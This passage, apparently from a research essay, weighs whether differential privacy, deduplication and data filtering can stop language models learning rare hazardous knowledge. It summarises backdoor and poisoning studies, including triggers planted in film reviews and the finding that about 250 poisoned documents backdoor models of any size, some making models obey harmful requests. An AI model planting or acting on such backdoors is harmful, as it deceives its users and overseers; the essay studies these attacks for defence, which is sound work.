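DP-SGD almost completely stopped the attack with 67 records, about halved its success with 673, and made no real difference with 3,367. With DP-SGD, an attacker needed roughly fifty times as many records for the same near-certain success. The exact factor is uncertain because the experiment tested only four record counts. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 95.8 percent by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

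Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows from group privacy, but group privacy explains only its direction, not the numbers. At ε = 1, the group formula allows the chance of success to grow by a factor of up to $e^{67}$ for 67 records. That is more than $10^{29}$, so the bound rules out nothing. The defence worked for far more records than the theorem can guarantee anything about, as the VaultGemma estimate would suggest.

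The value of ε also made little difference. With 673 records, the two private models differed by less than five percentage points, which is about the uncertainty in each result. A developer who tightened the guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 1 would have lost several points of ordinary accuracy for little extra protection against this attack.

They tested another defence, ONION, on the same attack. It uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. Attack success stayed between 6.8 and 8.3 percent whether there were 6 poisoned records or 3,367, because ONION removed the trigger from every test sentence. However, ONION needed something recognizable to delete.

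### Is it the clipping or the noise?

The *AMULET* experiment used clipping and noise together, so its results don't show which one stopped the backdoor. Earlier studies have conflicting findings on this. The answer matters because clipping alone reduces accuracy much less than clipping with noise does.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of poisoned images were longer than those of clean images and pointed in different directions. The difference in length was greater when the model had already learned the clean images, because their gradients had become short. DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly swapped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. It helped even with settings that gave no meaningful privacy, which suggests that much of the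 benefit came from clipping.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in a standard attack, the attacker tries to make each poisoned example's gradient as long as possible so that fewer examples are needed. Clipping removes that advantage and makes many attacks much less effective. But an attacker can adapt by choosing examples that still have a distinctive effect after clipping.

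Other work attributes the protection mainly to noise. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced a strong attack on image classifiers, cites Hong and colleagues for the view that gradient noise is the key factor. Its own test can't settle the question because it clipped the average gradient of each batch, not the gradient of each example. An attacker who knew the noise level could also design poisoned images to withstand it. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), strong enough random noise completely stopped a similar attack, but the method added the noise to the training images and also blended those images together.

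Two reviews of this research also reach different conclusions. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits both parts of DP-SGD, because clipping limits the length of poisoned gradients and noise makes their direction matter less. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports poor early results against backdoors in particular, and cites Jagielski and Oprea's claim that any protection may come from settings other than the noise.

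These findings are compatible if clipping stops attacks that rely on a few very large gradients, while noise is needed against many examples whose moderate gradients point in the same direction. The experiment by Noor and colleagues fits this explanation, since secrets that appeared 50 times leaked under clipping alone but not with noise added. Hazardous details in ordinary scientific prose probably resemble the second case.

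### A near-constant number of documents

Adding training data might not make a rare fact safer, even though the fact becomes a smaller share of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that more data didn't weaken backdoors in ordinary training. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish.

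Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

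This is a problem for any defence that relies on facts being rare as a proportion of the data. More data usually brings more copies of a fact, while the number needed to learn it may stay about the same. Souly and colleagues also found that poisoned examples taught the model less efficiently when many of them were in the same batch. Documents that mention a real fact are usually scattered through the training data, which should make the fact easier to learn.

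A cap on influence would probably raise the number of documents needed without making that number grow with the size of the dataset. In the VaultGemma estimate, the number of sequences needed was $\sigma/(q\sqrt{T})$, the inverse of the ratio that sets ε in the formula given earlier. When that formula holds, which requires more noise than VaultGemma used, the number depends on ε and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

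The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill some 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. If the gradients from those sequences were perfectly aligned, their combined influence would be more than eight times the accumulated noise, so VaultGemma's settings might not have stopped the attack. Real gradients would be less aligned, and only an experiment could show whether the attack would have succeeded.

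### How much is a backdoor like a fact?

A backdoor, like a rare fact, is a specific link that appears in few documents and has almost no effect on a model's average performance. Both experiments suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, and this probably applies to facts as well. The thresholds of 67, 250 or 673 examples probably don't carry over, and there are reasons to think facts could need either more examples or fewer.

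A model may need more examples to learn a fact than to learn a backdoor. An attacker uses the same trigger and the same kind of output every time, so the gradients agree closely, whereas documents that mention a real fact differ in wording and in what else they discuss. A model must also recognize a question about the fact in many forms, while a backdoor has to respond only to one fixed phrase. A technical procedure also contains much more information than the backdoor outputs in these experiments. In the *AMULET* experiment, the model only had to choose one of two labels, and Souly and colleagues' models only had to write nonsense. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples.

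Other differences could make facts easier to learn than the poisoned examples in these experiments, which got no help from the rest of the training data. The poisoned film reviews contradict the clean ones, since a plainly negative sentence may carry a positive label. A true technical detail is consistent with the other training data on its subject, and related documents may teach part of it.

Waheed and colleagues also tested a different stage of training. They fine-tuned a model that already understood English, updating only a small set of added parameters, whereas hazardous knowledge mostly enters during pretraining, when a model learns language and facts together. A more relevant test would plant harmless invented facts in a private pretraining run, varying their wording and the number of copies.

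### Frequent passages in VaultGemma

VaultGemma offers some evidence from real pretraining data. Google tested it on a broad sample of about a million passages and found no memorized text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that most passages in such a sample probably occurred only once, and that models rarely memorize those anyway. They instead tested passages chosen for their frequency.

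The researchers used passages of 100 tokens that appear at least five times in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection. Each passage's opening was always followed by the same ending, and they excluded endings that just repeated a few tokens. This left 14,460 passages. As in Google's test, each model was given a passage's first 50 tokens and had to produce the next 50.

| Model | Exact match | Within 10% of the tokens |
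|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30 percent fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on similar data without differential privacy. Part of that difference may come from size, since Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters and larger models tend to memorize more. With five attempts per passage, the share of passages reproduced rose to 9.8 percent for VaultGemma and 13.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B. Differential privacy therefore removed all detectable memorization from the broad sample but less than a third of it from the frequent passages.

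This doesn't contradict VaultGemma's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and treats every copy as a separate unit. Group privacy also shows that five copies alone would not explain the result. If each passage had appeared in exactly five training sequences and the model had no other way to predict its ending, VaultGemma's ε and δ would keep the chance of reproducing any one passage below one in a million. We would then expect no matches among the 14,460 passages, but VaultGemma matched about 1,100.

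If the guarantee holds, nearly all of those passages must have appeared in more than five sequences or been partly predictable from similar text. Both explanations are plausible, since five was the minimum count in the Pile, VaultGemma's training data was much larger, and some passages may have been standard text with many near-copies. But predictability can't explain every match. VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random, so it must have learned the hash from repeated copies.

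The result is discouraging for hazardous knowledge, but it is limited to exact wording, and a fact can be common even if no single wording of it is. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's exact matches fell to 4.3 percent. Someone looking for a technical detail would usually need far less text than that and would accept a paraphrase.

### Could the cap cover more than a sequence?

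A developer could respond by limiting the influence of units larger than a sequence. The simplest way is to keep the per-sequence guarantee but make it strict enough to cover groups. Extending VaultGemma's ε of 2 from one sequence to any group of 250 would require a per-sequence ε of about 0.008. In the worked case from Abadi and colleagues given earlier, ε was about five times $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. On that basis, VaultGemma would need about thirteen times as much noise. Sinha and McKenna say that how well a private model learns depends mostly on the amount of noise relative to batch size, so this increase would seriously harm a model that already does poorly.

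Making each document a unit, rather than each sequence, would stop a long document from gaining influence because the pipeline had split it into several sequences. It could also treat repeated samples of the same document as one unit. If the average document is about as long as a sequence, the number of units and the noise would hardly change. Long works would lose the most. A handbook of 150,000 tokens fills nearly 150 sequences, but it would have no more influence than a short forum post. Two documents that state the same fact would still count as two units, even if one was a near-copy of the other.

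The unit could also be everything that one person wrote. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where data maps clearly to users. It would stop one author from teaching the model a detail by posting it a hundred times, but not a hundred people who each posted it once. Much web text also has no identifiable author. A developer could group pages by website instead, but then an encyclopedia with millions of articles would have the influence of a single unit. The model would lose a large source of reliable knowledge, while a hazardous detail on twenty small websites would still have the influence of twenty units.

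Only grouping by subject, the compromise suggested earlier, would deal with independent documents that agree. Suppose software sorted VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences into a million topics. Each batch of about 518,000 units would then include about half of the topics. By the same approximation as before, an ε of 2 would require a noise multiplier of about 400, compared with the 0.61 that VaultGemma used. McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people for a billion-parameter model, which also implies that a million units would be far too few.

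Topic-level protection with a small ε requires the model to answer questions about diabetes almost as if it had never read about diabetes, apart from what it could infer from other topics. This is the main drawback of topic-level protection, and more compute couldn't remove it because the guarantee requires it. Capping the influence of only a few chosen topics would avoid this, but the developer would again need to know which material is dangerous.

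## Does deduplication remove facts or only wording?

Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text from training data, so it mostly removes wording rather than facts. A model can still learn a fact from the remaining copy, or from other authors who state it in their own words. Many developers already deduplicate because it saves computation and usually gives a better model, so reducing the number of copies of a hazardous detail this way would take little extra work. Having fewer copies helps because a cap on each example's influence protects much less when several documents contain the same detail.

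### Three ways to find a copy

Exact substring matching looks for long runs of identical text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined a dataset into one string and built a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every ending of that string. For "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. If a passage occurs twice, two endings start with it, and sorting puts them side by side, like "ana" and "anana". A program can then find repeats by comparing neighbours in the list instead of comparing every pair of documents. Where two examples shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the researchers cut the shared passage from one of them.

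MinHash compares whole documents. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs of tokens, here five tokens long. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To estimate it quickly, a program gives every run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals $s$. Lee and colleagues kept 9,000 numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and examined any pair that agreed on a whole group. The probability of that is

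$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

which is about 30 percent at $s = 0.7$ and over 99 percent at $s = 0.8$. They then confirmed a pair as duplicates only if editing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

The third method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. A program deletes documents whose embeddings are closer together than some threshold.

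Suppose that Tarn blue, an invented pottery glaze, turns green in a kiln that gets too hot, and that five texts state this:

1. A 400-token guide: "Tarn blue turns green if you fire it above 1,140 degrees."
2. An edited copy of the guide, with one token in every forty changed: "Tarn blue goes green if you fire it above 1,140 degrees."
3. A 3,000-token forum thread on many subjects, with an 80-token quotation from the guide: "The guide warns that Tarn blue turns green if you fire it above 1,140 degrees."
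4. A magazine's retelling of the guide: "Past 1,140 degrees, you will open the kiln to green pots instead of Tarn blue ones."
5. A kiln repair manual: "If Tarn blue comes out green, the thermostat has let the kiln pass 1,140."

| Text | Substring matching | MinHash | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guide | kept | kept | kept |
| 2. Edited copy | kept | removed | removed |
| 3. Forum thread | quotation removed | kept | probably kept |
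| 4. Retelling | kept | kept | probably removed |
| 5. Repair manual | kept | kept | probably kept |

The edited copy has no run of 50 unchanged tokens, so substring matching misses it. Its similarity to the guide is about 0.78, so MinHash would flag the pair about 94 percent of the time. No method removes the repair manual, because most of it is about something else. Using all three methods together would still leave two statements of the fact.

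### Losing facts by accident

MinHash can also delete facts that appear nowhere else. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4, a large collection of web pages, came from templates. The words that differ between such pages are the facts. For example, two flight advertisements were identical except for the cities, the dates and the number of flights a week.

If fifty glazes each had a page with the same layout, and only the name, colour and temperature changed, MinHash deduplication could keep one page and delete the other 49, along with their firing temperatures. It could remove templated data sheets on chemicals in the same way, whether or not the chemicals are dangerous. A developer couldn't rely on this as a defence, because the remaining page might be the dangerous one, and deduplication usually wouldn't remove a detail written in ordinary prose.

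### Fewer copies at full strength

Deduplication limits a text's influence only loosely, because it reduces the number of copies but not how much each remaining copy can change the model. In the earlier toy batch, the rare example appeared only once, so deduplication would keep it and it would still dominate the update. Deduplication also gives no differential privacy guarantee (ε), because it doesn't bound the effect of the last copy.

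Deduplication greatly reduces verbatim recall. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.926 percent of the tokens the model produced were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 0.189 percent after MinHash deduplication and 0.138 percent after substring matching. A second pass over the deduplicated data, which in effect gives the model another copy of every text, raised these shares to 0.264 and 0.168 percent.

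In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a million samples from two of the same models. The ordinary model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained on data deduplicated by substring matching reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. They also found that models repeated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Reducing the number of copies therefore reduces recitation by a much larger factor, which helps the defence.

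The reduction is smaller by other measures. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) examined Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile with and without deduplication, and reported that the deduplicated versions memorized only slightly less of their training data, possibly because they went through it one and a half times. The tests also differ, since unprompted text mostly reveals passages with very many copies, where deduplication removes the most, while the Pythia figure is the share of all training sequences that were memorized.

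In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted models with the beginnings of training passages. The models could sometimes complete a passage word for word even when the training data contained only a few copies of it. Deduplication reduced this for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more.

### Altered copies add up

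One likely reason is that a passage with many exact copies also has many altered ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to a model's memory of the original. They further trained four small language models on text that included invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They tested how reliably an attack could detect that a passage had been in the training data, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

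A copy with 10 percent of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. A copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Paraphrases contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much, and those that shared more wording with the original contributed more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and only a little on shared meaning.

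They also searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already used MinHash to remove about half of the source data. They chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage also had roughly 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. They estimate that deduplication by 50-token substring matching would leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage within 20 edits. If each counts as 0.3 of an exact copy and the effects add up, together they would have the effect of 750 exact copies.

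These passages are extreme cases, and a rare technical detail won't have thousands of altered copies. Some are templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, and a model can memorize their layout without learning much about any one commune. The result is more worrying for a dangerous document that people repost with small changes, because each repost would still strengthen the model's memory of it.

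### Does the model know less afterwards?

A model can lose the wording of a text and still retain the facts in it. Lee and colleagues noted that some tasks, such as answering questions without a source to consult, need memorized facts, but they didn't test whether deduplication harms performance on those tasks.

The available scores suggest that deduplication may help models learn facts. In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web pages from SlimPajama and from its less deduplicated source. The model trained on SlimPajama scored 17.71 percent on TriviaQA, compared with 15.89 percent for the other. Its scores were also higher on two other tests of general knowledge, at 5.71 compared with 3.3 and 4.6 compared with 4.13, while its average over all twelve tasks was only 0.6 points higher. SlimPajama's makers had also cleaned the data in other ways,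 so deduplication may not explain all of the improvement.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, offer an explanation based on forgetting. They resumed training a seven-billion-parameter model from several points in its original run and added passages about invented people and events. Each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either in identical copies or in paraphrases. After each appearance, they measured how much probability the model assigned to the right answers.

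Identical copies produced a bigger immediate gain, even on questions in different words, but the model also lost that gain faster. By step 2,000 the two groups had improved by similar amounts. Chang and colleagues describe the speed of forgetting with a decay constant $a$, where a larger $a$ means faster forgetting:

$$\Delta R \approx -a \cdot \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change, between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the last exposure, in the share of the gain that the model keeps. On reworded statements, the constant was 0.25 for identical copies and 0.23 for paraphrases when training resumed from the middle of the run. On questions that required combining several sentences, it was 0.20 and 0.15. They argue that deduplicated data gives better models partly because varied text slows forgetting and partly because identical copies make a model more likely to recite.

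The evidence is mixed. When training resumed late in the run, the model forgot reworded statements at the same rate whether it had seen copies or paraphrases, and it forgot combined facts faster after paraphrases. The experiment also compares ten copies with ten paraphrases, whereas deduplication reduces ten copies to one, which should weaken the model's knowledge of that fact.

The gain must come from other facts. If a developer removes half the data and trains for just as long, the model sees each remaining text about twice as often on average. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact if it forgets each exposure before the next. If so, shorter gaps between exposures would let it learn more facts, including a hazardous detail that three authors had each stated once in their own words.

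A newer method from He and colleagues keeps every document but samples text with uncommon wording up to ten times as often as text with common wording. This improved all twelve scores, but it gives rare text more influence, which is the opposite of what the defence needs. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual training dataset built by removing near-duplicates with MinHash, then repeating some of the surviving documents based partly on how many duplicates they had. Models improved even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. A developer who wanted deduplication to suppress hazards would have to give up that improvement, at least for much-copied documents.

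### Retellings teach more than copies

The most direct recent test measured models' knowledge of what documents state. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too new to be in their models' training data. They had language models paraphrase each document and retell it as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed a seven-billion-parameter model's original training for 100 steps, with the same amount of text about the documents in every condition.

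| Text added to training | Facts stated in the document | Facts to infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Document, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The figures are the share of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. The model that saw only the retellings did best, although the retellings contained the answers' exact phrases less often. When it had to complete a statement with the document's own phrase, it did worse than the models that had seen the documents, but better than the model with no added text. In a related experiment with models of several sizes, the advantage of adding retellings was small at one billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion.

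Paraphrases were hardly better than repetition in this test, which used batches of 1,024 sequences. With small batches, they helped models of seven billion parameters or more. The researchers think that larger batches mix repeated text with more other material, which prevents some of the overfitting that paraphrasing would prevent. This could explain why Chang and colleagues, who used large batches, found less benefit than an earlier study with small ones. The paraphrases still taught the model about as much as identical copies did. This matters more for the defence, because deduplication by wording would remove most of the copies and leave most of the paraphrases.

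Larger models may also treat different wordings of the same content more like duplicates. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that 1,000 documents and their translations produced in models of different sizes. The gradients mostly reflected the language and other surface features in small models, but the gradients for a document and its translation pointed in increasingly similar directions as models became more capable.

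Kazdan and colleagues describe each document's gradient as the sum of a part common to all documents, a part due to its meaning and a part due to its wording. Once the common part is removed and the rest is scaled to length 1, $\rho$ is the share of the squared length due to meaning. If $k$ documents state the same thing in independent wordings, the meaning parts line up and add to $k\sqrt{\rho}$, while the wording parts partly cancel and add to only about $\sqrt{k(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 20 documents, the meaning parts add to 6.3 and the wording parts to about 4.2, even though meaning accounts for only a tenth of each document's remaining squared length.

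This seems to conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memory depends on tokens. But they tested small models' memory for exact passages, and they caution that larger models may behave differently. Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients and didn't test whether a model learns a fact from translations of it.

### One copied document or many authors

Deduplication could help most when the hazardous knowledge is in one much-copied document. Suppose 300 websites host the same manual. MinHash would remove nearly all the full copies, and substring matching would remove most long quotations. The model could still learn from the remaining copy, but a per-sequence cap would then apply to one copy instead of 300. With VaultGemma's settings, the formal guarantee would be useless for a detail repeated in 300 copies but strong for a detail in a single sequence. Kandpal and colleagues recommend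 deduplication even for models trained with differential privacy, because near-duplicates can have a large combined effect. The developer would also have to avoid sampling the remaining copy repeatedly.

If twenty authors each explained the same procedure in their own words, deduplication by wording would remove almost nothing. Their explanations would make up a slightly larger share of the remaining data. If they included a tutorial, a review and a forum answer, a large model might learn more from them than from twenty copies of one paper. Large datasets contain many such overlaps. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressive deduplication leaves paraphrased templates and web pages that repeat one another's meaning.

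Matching by embeddings could remove some of the twenty explanations, but it compares whole documents, so it would miss a dangerous paragraph in a paper on another subject. A looser threshold would remove more of the explanations, but it would also delete many of the textbooks, reviews and tutorials from which a model learns harmless science.

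## Is dangerous knowledge rare enough for this to work?

Some dangerous knowledge is probably rare enough for a cap on influence to suppress it, but nobody has measured how much of it is. The cap matters only for details of middling rarity, because a model won't learn the rarest ones even without a cap and will learn the common ones despite it. A capable model may also work out some details it has never read.

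### Four meanings of "narrow"

People often describe the dangerous part of a subject as narrow. They may mean that few documents contain it, that it concerns few topics, that few experts have it, or that it is a small part of a larger procedure. A cap acts only on the number of training examples that contain a detail, and that number can be large in the other three cases. Pottery offers harmless examples, here with invented counts:

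| Meaning of "narrow" | Example | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Few documents | Firing temperature of a discontinued glaze, printed in one old catalogue | 1 |
| Few topics | Everything about crystalline glazes | Thousands |
| Few experts | A repair method that thirty museum conservators use and write about | Hundreds |
| Small part of a procedure | Kneading the clay before shaping it | Tens of thousands |

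A cap on per-example influence could keep a model from learning the glaze temperature. It would hardly affect what the model learns about kneading the clay, although skipping that step can ruin the pot.

The number of experts in a subject is a poor guide to the number of documents about it. Thirty specialists may publish hundreds of papers yet never write down a trick they only show one another in the workshop. A complete procedure can also be absent from the training data even though each of its steps is common. A cap on per-example influence would then have nothing rare to suppress, and the danger would depend on whether the model could combine the steps.

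### How much related text is there?

The best available figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark, then searched their training data for those terms. In the main training set of 500 billion tokens, 8.42 percent of documents contained at least two of these terms.

The keyword search greatly overstates the share of dangerous text, because many of its terms are ordinary words in medicine and public health. In the smaller set for the final stage of training, it flagged 9.36 percent of documents, and a trained classifier reduced this to 4.96 percent. The documents still flagged included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Others covered biology but were hardly dangerous, such as a review of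 whether microbes cause Crohn's disease. O'Brien and colleagues think their false-positive rate is high, though they did not measure it on the training data. The filter may also have missed some relevant text, since they trained the classifier only on English.

The 8.42 percent figure does show that the surrounding knowledge is common. In a collection of a hundred million documents, that is more than eight million, many of them about how viruses spread, how the immune system responds or how laboratories study both. A cap on each example's influence would leave most of that knowledge in place.

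O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. Their experiment can't show how small, because the filter removed about a twelfth of the documents at once. Even a tiny share of the training data can contain many examples. If one in every hundred million of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences contained a certain detail, the model would have 127 sequences to learn it from.

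### Tracing answers to their sources

A more direct approach would be to trace a model's correct answers to hazard questions back to the training documents responsible. No published study seems to have done this for pretraining. The closest is in the paper on *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for estimating how much each piece of training data affects a model's behaviour.

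They started with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the WMDP biology documents. They then estimated how much each token had helped the model answer WMDP questions. Retraining without the most helpful 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent.

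Some text therefore mattered far more than the rest, which mildly supports the idea that a few passages carry the knowledge. But 10 percent of this data is 13 million tokens, enough to fill about 12,700 of their training sequences. They also chose most of the data for its relevance, so the result is weak evidence of how many documents would teach the same things in a general web collection.

Tracing answers through pretraining would be harder. Quirke and colleagues used a method that follows each example's effect through every training step. In a small test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining the model. The correlation was below 0.3 for the two methods that need less compute and work from a single finished model.

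### How often must a model meet a fact?

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model OLMo-7B on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in twelve languages. For each fact, the study counted the documents in the model's training data that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The chance of a right answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93.

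For English, a cut-off of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. This is only a rough guide, because the cut-off was right 82 percent of the time and the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have done nearly as well. The count can also overstate exposure, since it includes documents that mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. Counting exact copies of a sentence can only understate exposure because, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, it misses a reprint with different punctuation.

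The cut-offs ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues think the low ones are partly due to the model having learned facts in English that it could use in other languages with the same alphabet. A model may therefore have learned about a hazard in one language even if it is rarely mentioned in another.

Scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model reproduced papers' bibliographic details more accurately as their citation counts rose, but the improvement levelled off at around 1,100 citations. The sample had only 81 records, though, and a model that can name a paper's authors may not have learned its contents.

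Using invented facts lets researchers control exactly how often each one appears in training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of imaginary people. The models could store about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, but only about one bit per parameter with 100 exposures.

When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures to each fact, they stored slightly less than models that had 100 exposures and no junk. When a special token was added to the start of the useful text, models stored half as much as they did without junk, instead of a twentieth. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a website's name before its text, which lets the model learn which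 sources are rich in facts. For this reason, a model may learn a dangerous detail more easily from a scientific journal than from a forum.

These figures describe how much a model can store in total, so they don't give a minimum for any single fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a minimum in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies with web text in varying proportions. When biographies made up 30 percent of the data, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts in them. When they made up 40 percent, it learned about 80 percent of the facts.

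Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a 70-million-parameter model trained on each person's biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. The 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200 exposures to each biography.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits, and training puts each bit where it reduces the average loss most. One bit about a fact that makes up a share $f$ of the data reduces the loss by about $f$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as $A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit spent on web text reduces it by $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The fact is then worth storing only if

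$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

This makes the threshold a share of the data, while Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. Both findings can be right. A poisoned document contained a long stretch of gibberish, so learning one simple rule lowered the loss on many tokens, whereas knowing a birth date lowers it on only a few. Gu and colleagues' main experiments also used small models, in which web text competed strongly for capacity. A larger model may have room for a single hazardous fact even if it makes up a tiny share of the data.

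In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found another obstacle, which probably matters less for hazardous knowledge. They also trained on invented biographies and tested the model with new wordings. The model first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then stalled, and it learned facts about individuals only after the stall. During the stall, it developed the internal connections that link a name to the facts stored about that person. When the researchers gave a new model these connections from a trained one, the stall disappeared.

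The stall was shorter when some people appeared very often, because the connections the model developed for them apparently also worked for everyone else. A large language model has millions of common facts from which to develop such connections, so it has probably passed the stall by the time it is trained on a rare hazardous fact.

### The window in which a cap matters

Suppose an ordinary model needs $n_0$ exposures to learn a certain kind of fact and a capped model needs $n_1$. The cap makes a difference only to facts that appear between $n_0$ and $n_1$ times in the training data, because neither model learns rarer facts and both learn more common ones.

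As a rough illustration, if $n_0$ were 100, close to the English cut-off for OLMo, and a cap raised that number fiftyfold, roughly as DP-SGD did for the poisoned film reviews, the window would run from 100 to $n_1 = 5{,}000$ exposures.

| Exposures to the fact | Ordinary model | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | not learned | not learned |
| 500 | learned | not learned |
| 50,000 | learned | learned |

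Real limits would be gradual and would vary with the fact, the model and the training settings. The window could be much smaller under the estimate for VaultGemma, which ranges from dozens to a few thousand sequences.

A wide window would also remove a lot of ordinary knowledge. If exposure counts follow a Zipf distribution, the number of facts with at least $n$ exposures is proportional to $1/n$. The ordinary model would then learn fifty times as many facts as the capped one, so the cap would remove 98 percent of the facts the ordinary model learns. The loss is smaller if we weight each fact by how often it comes up. If the most common fact had 100 million exposures, the facts in the window would account for about 28 percent of all mentions of facts that the ordinary model learns. A narrower window would remove less ordinary knowledge but also fewer hazards.

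Nobody knows how many hazards fall inside the window, but there is reason to expect fewer than the word "rare" suggests. An ordinary model that can explain a hazard has had enough exposure to learn it or enough related knowledge to infer it. Even the small Zephyr-7B answered most of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so much of that material is probably well above the lower limit, though whether it is also above the upper limit is unknown.

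### Larger models and repeated data

Larger models can learn rarer facts, which moves the lower limit down. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold fell with model size $M$ as $M^{-1.15}$, so a tenfold increase in size lowers it about fourteenfold. If a model with seven billion parameters needs 100 exposures, one with 70 billion would need about seven. At 700 billion the formula would give half an exposure, so it can't hold indefinitely. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in three families of real models, though they had to use Wikipedia page views in place of exposure counts.

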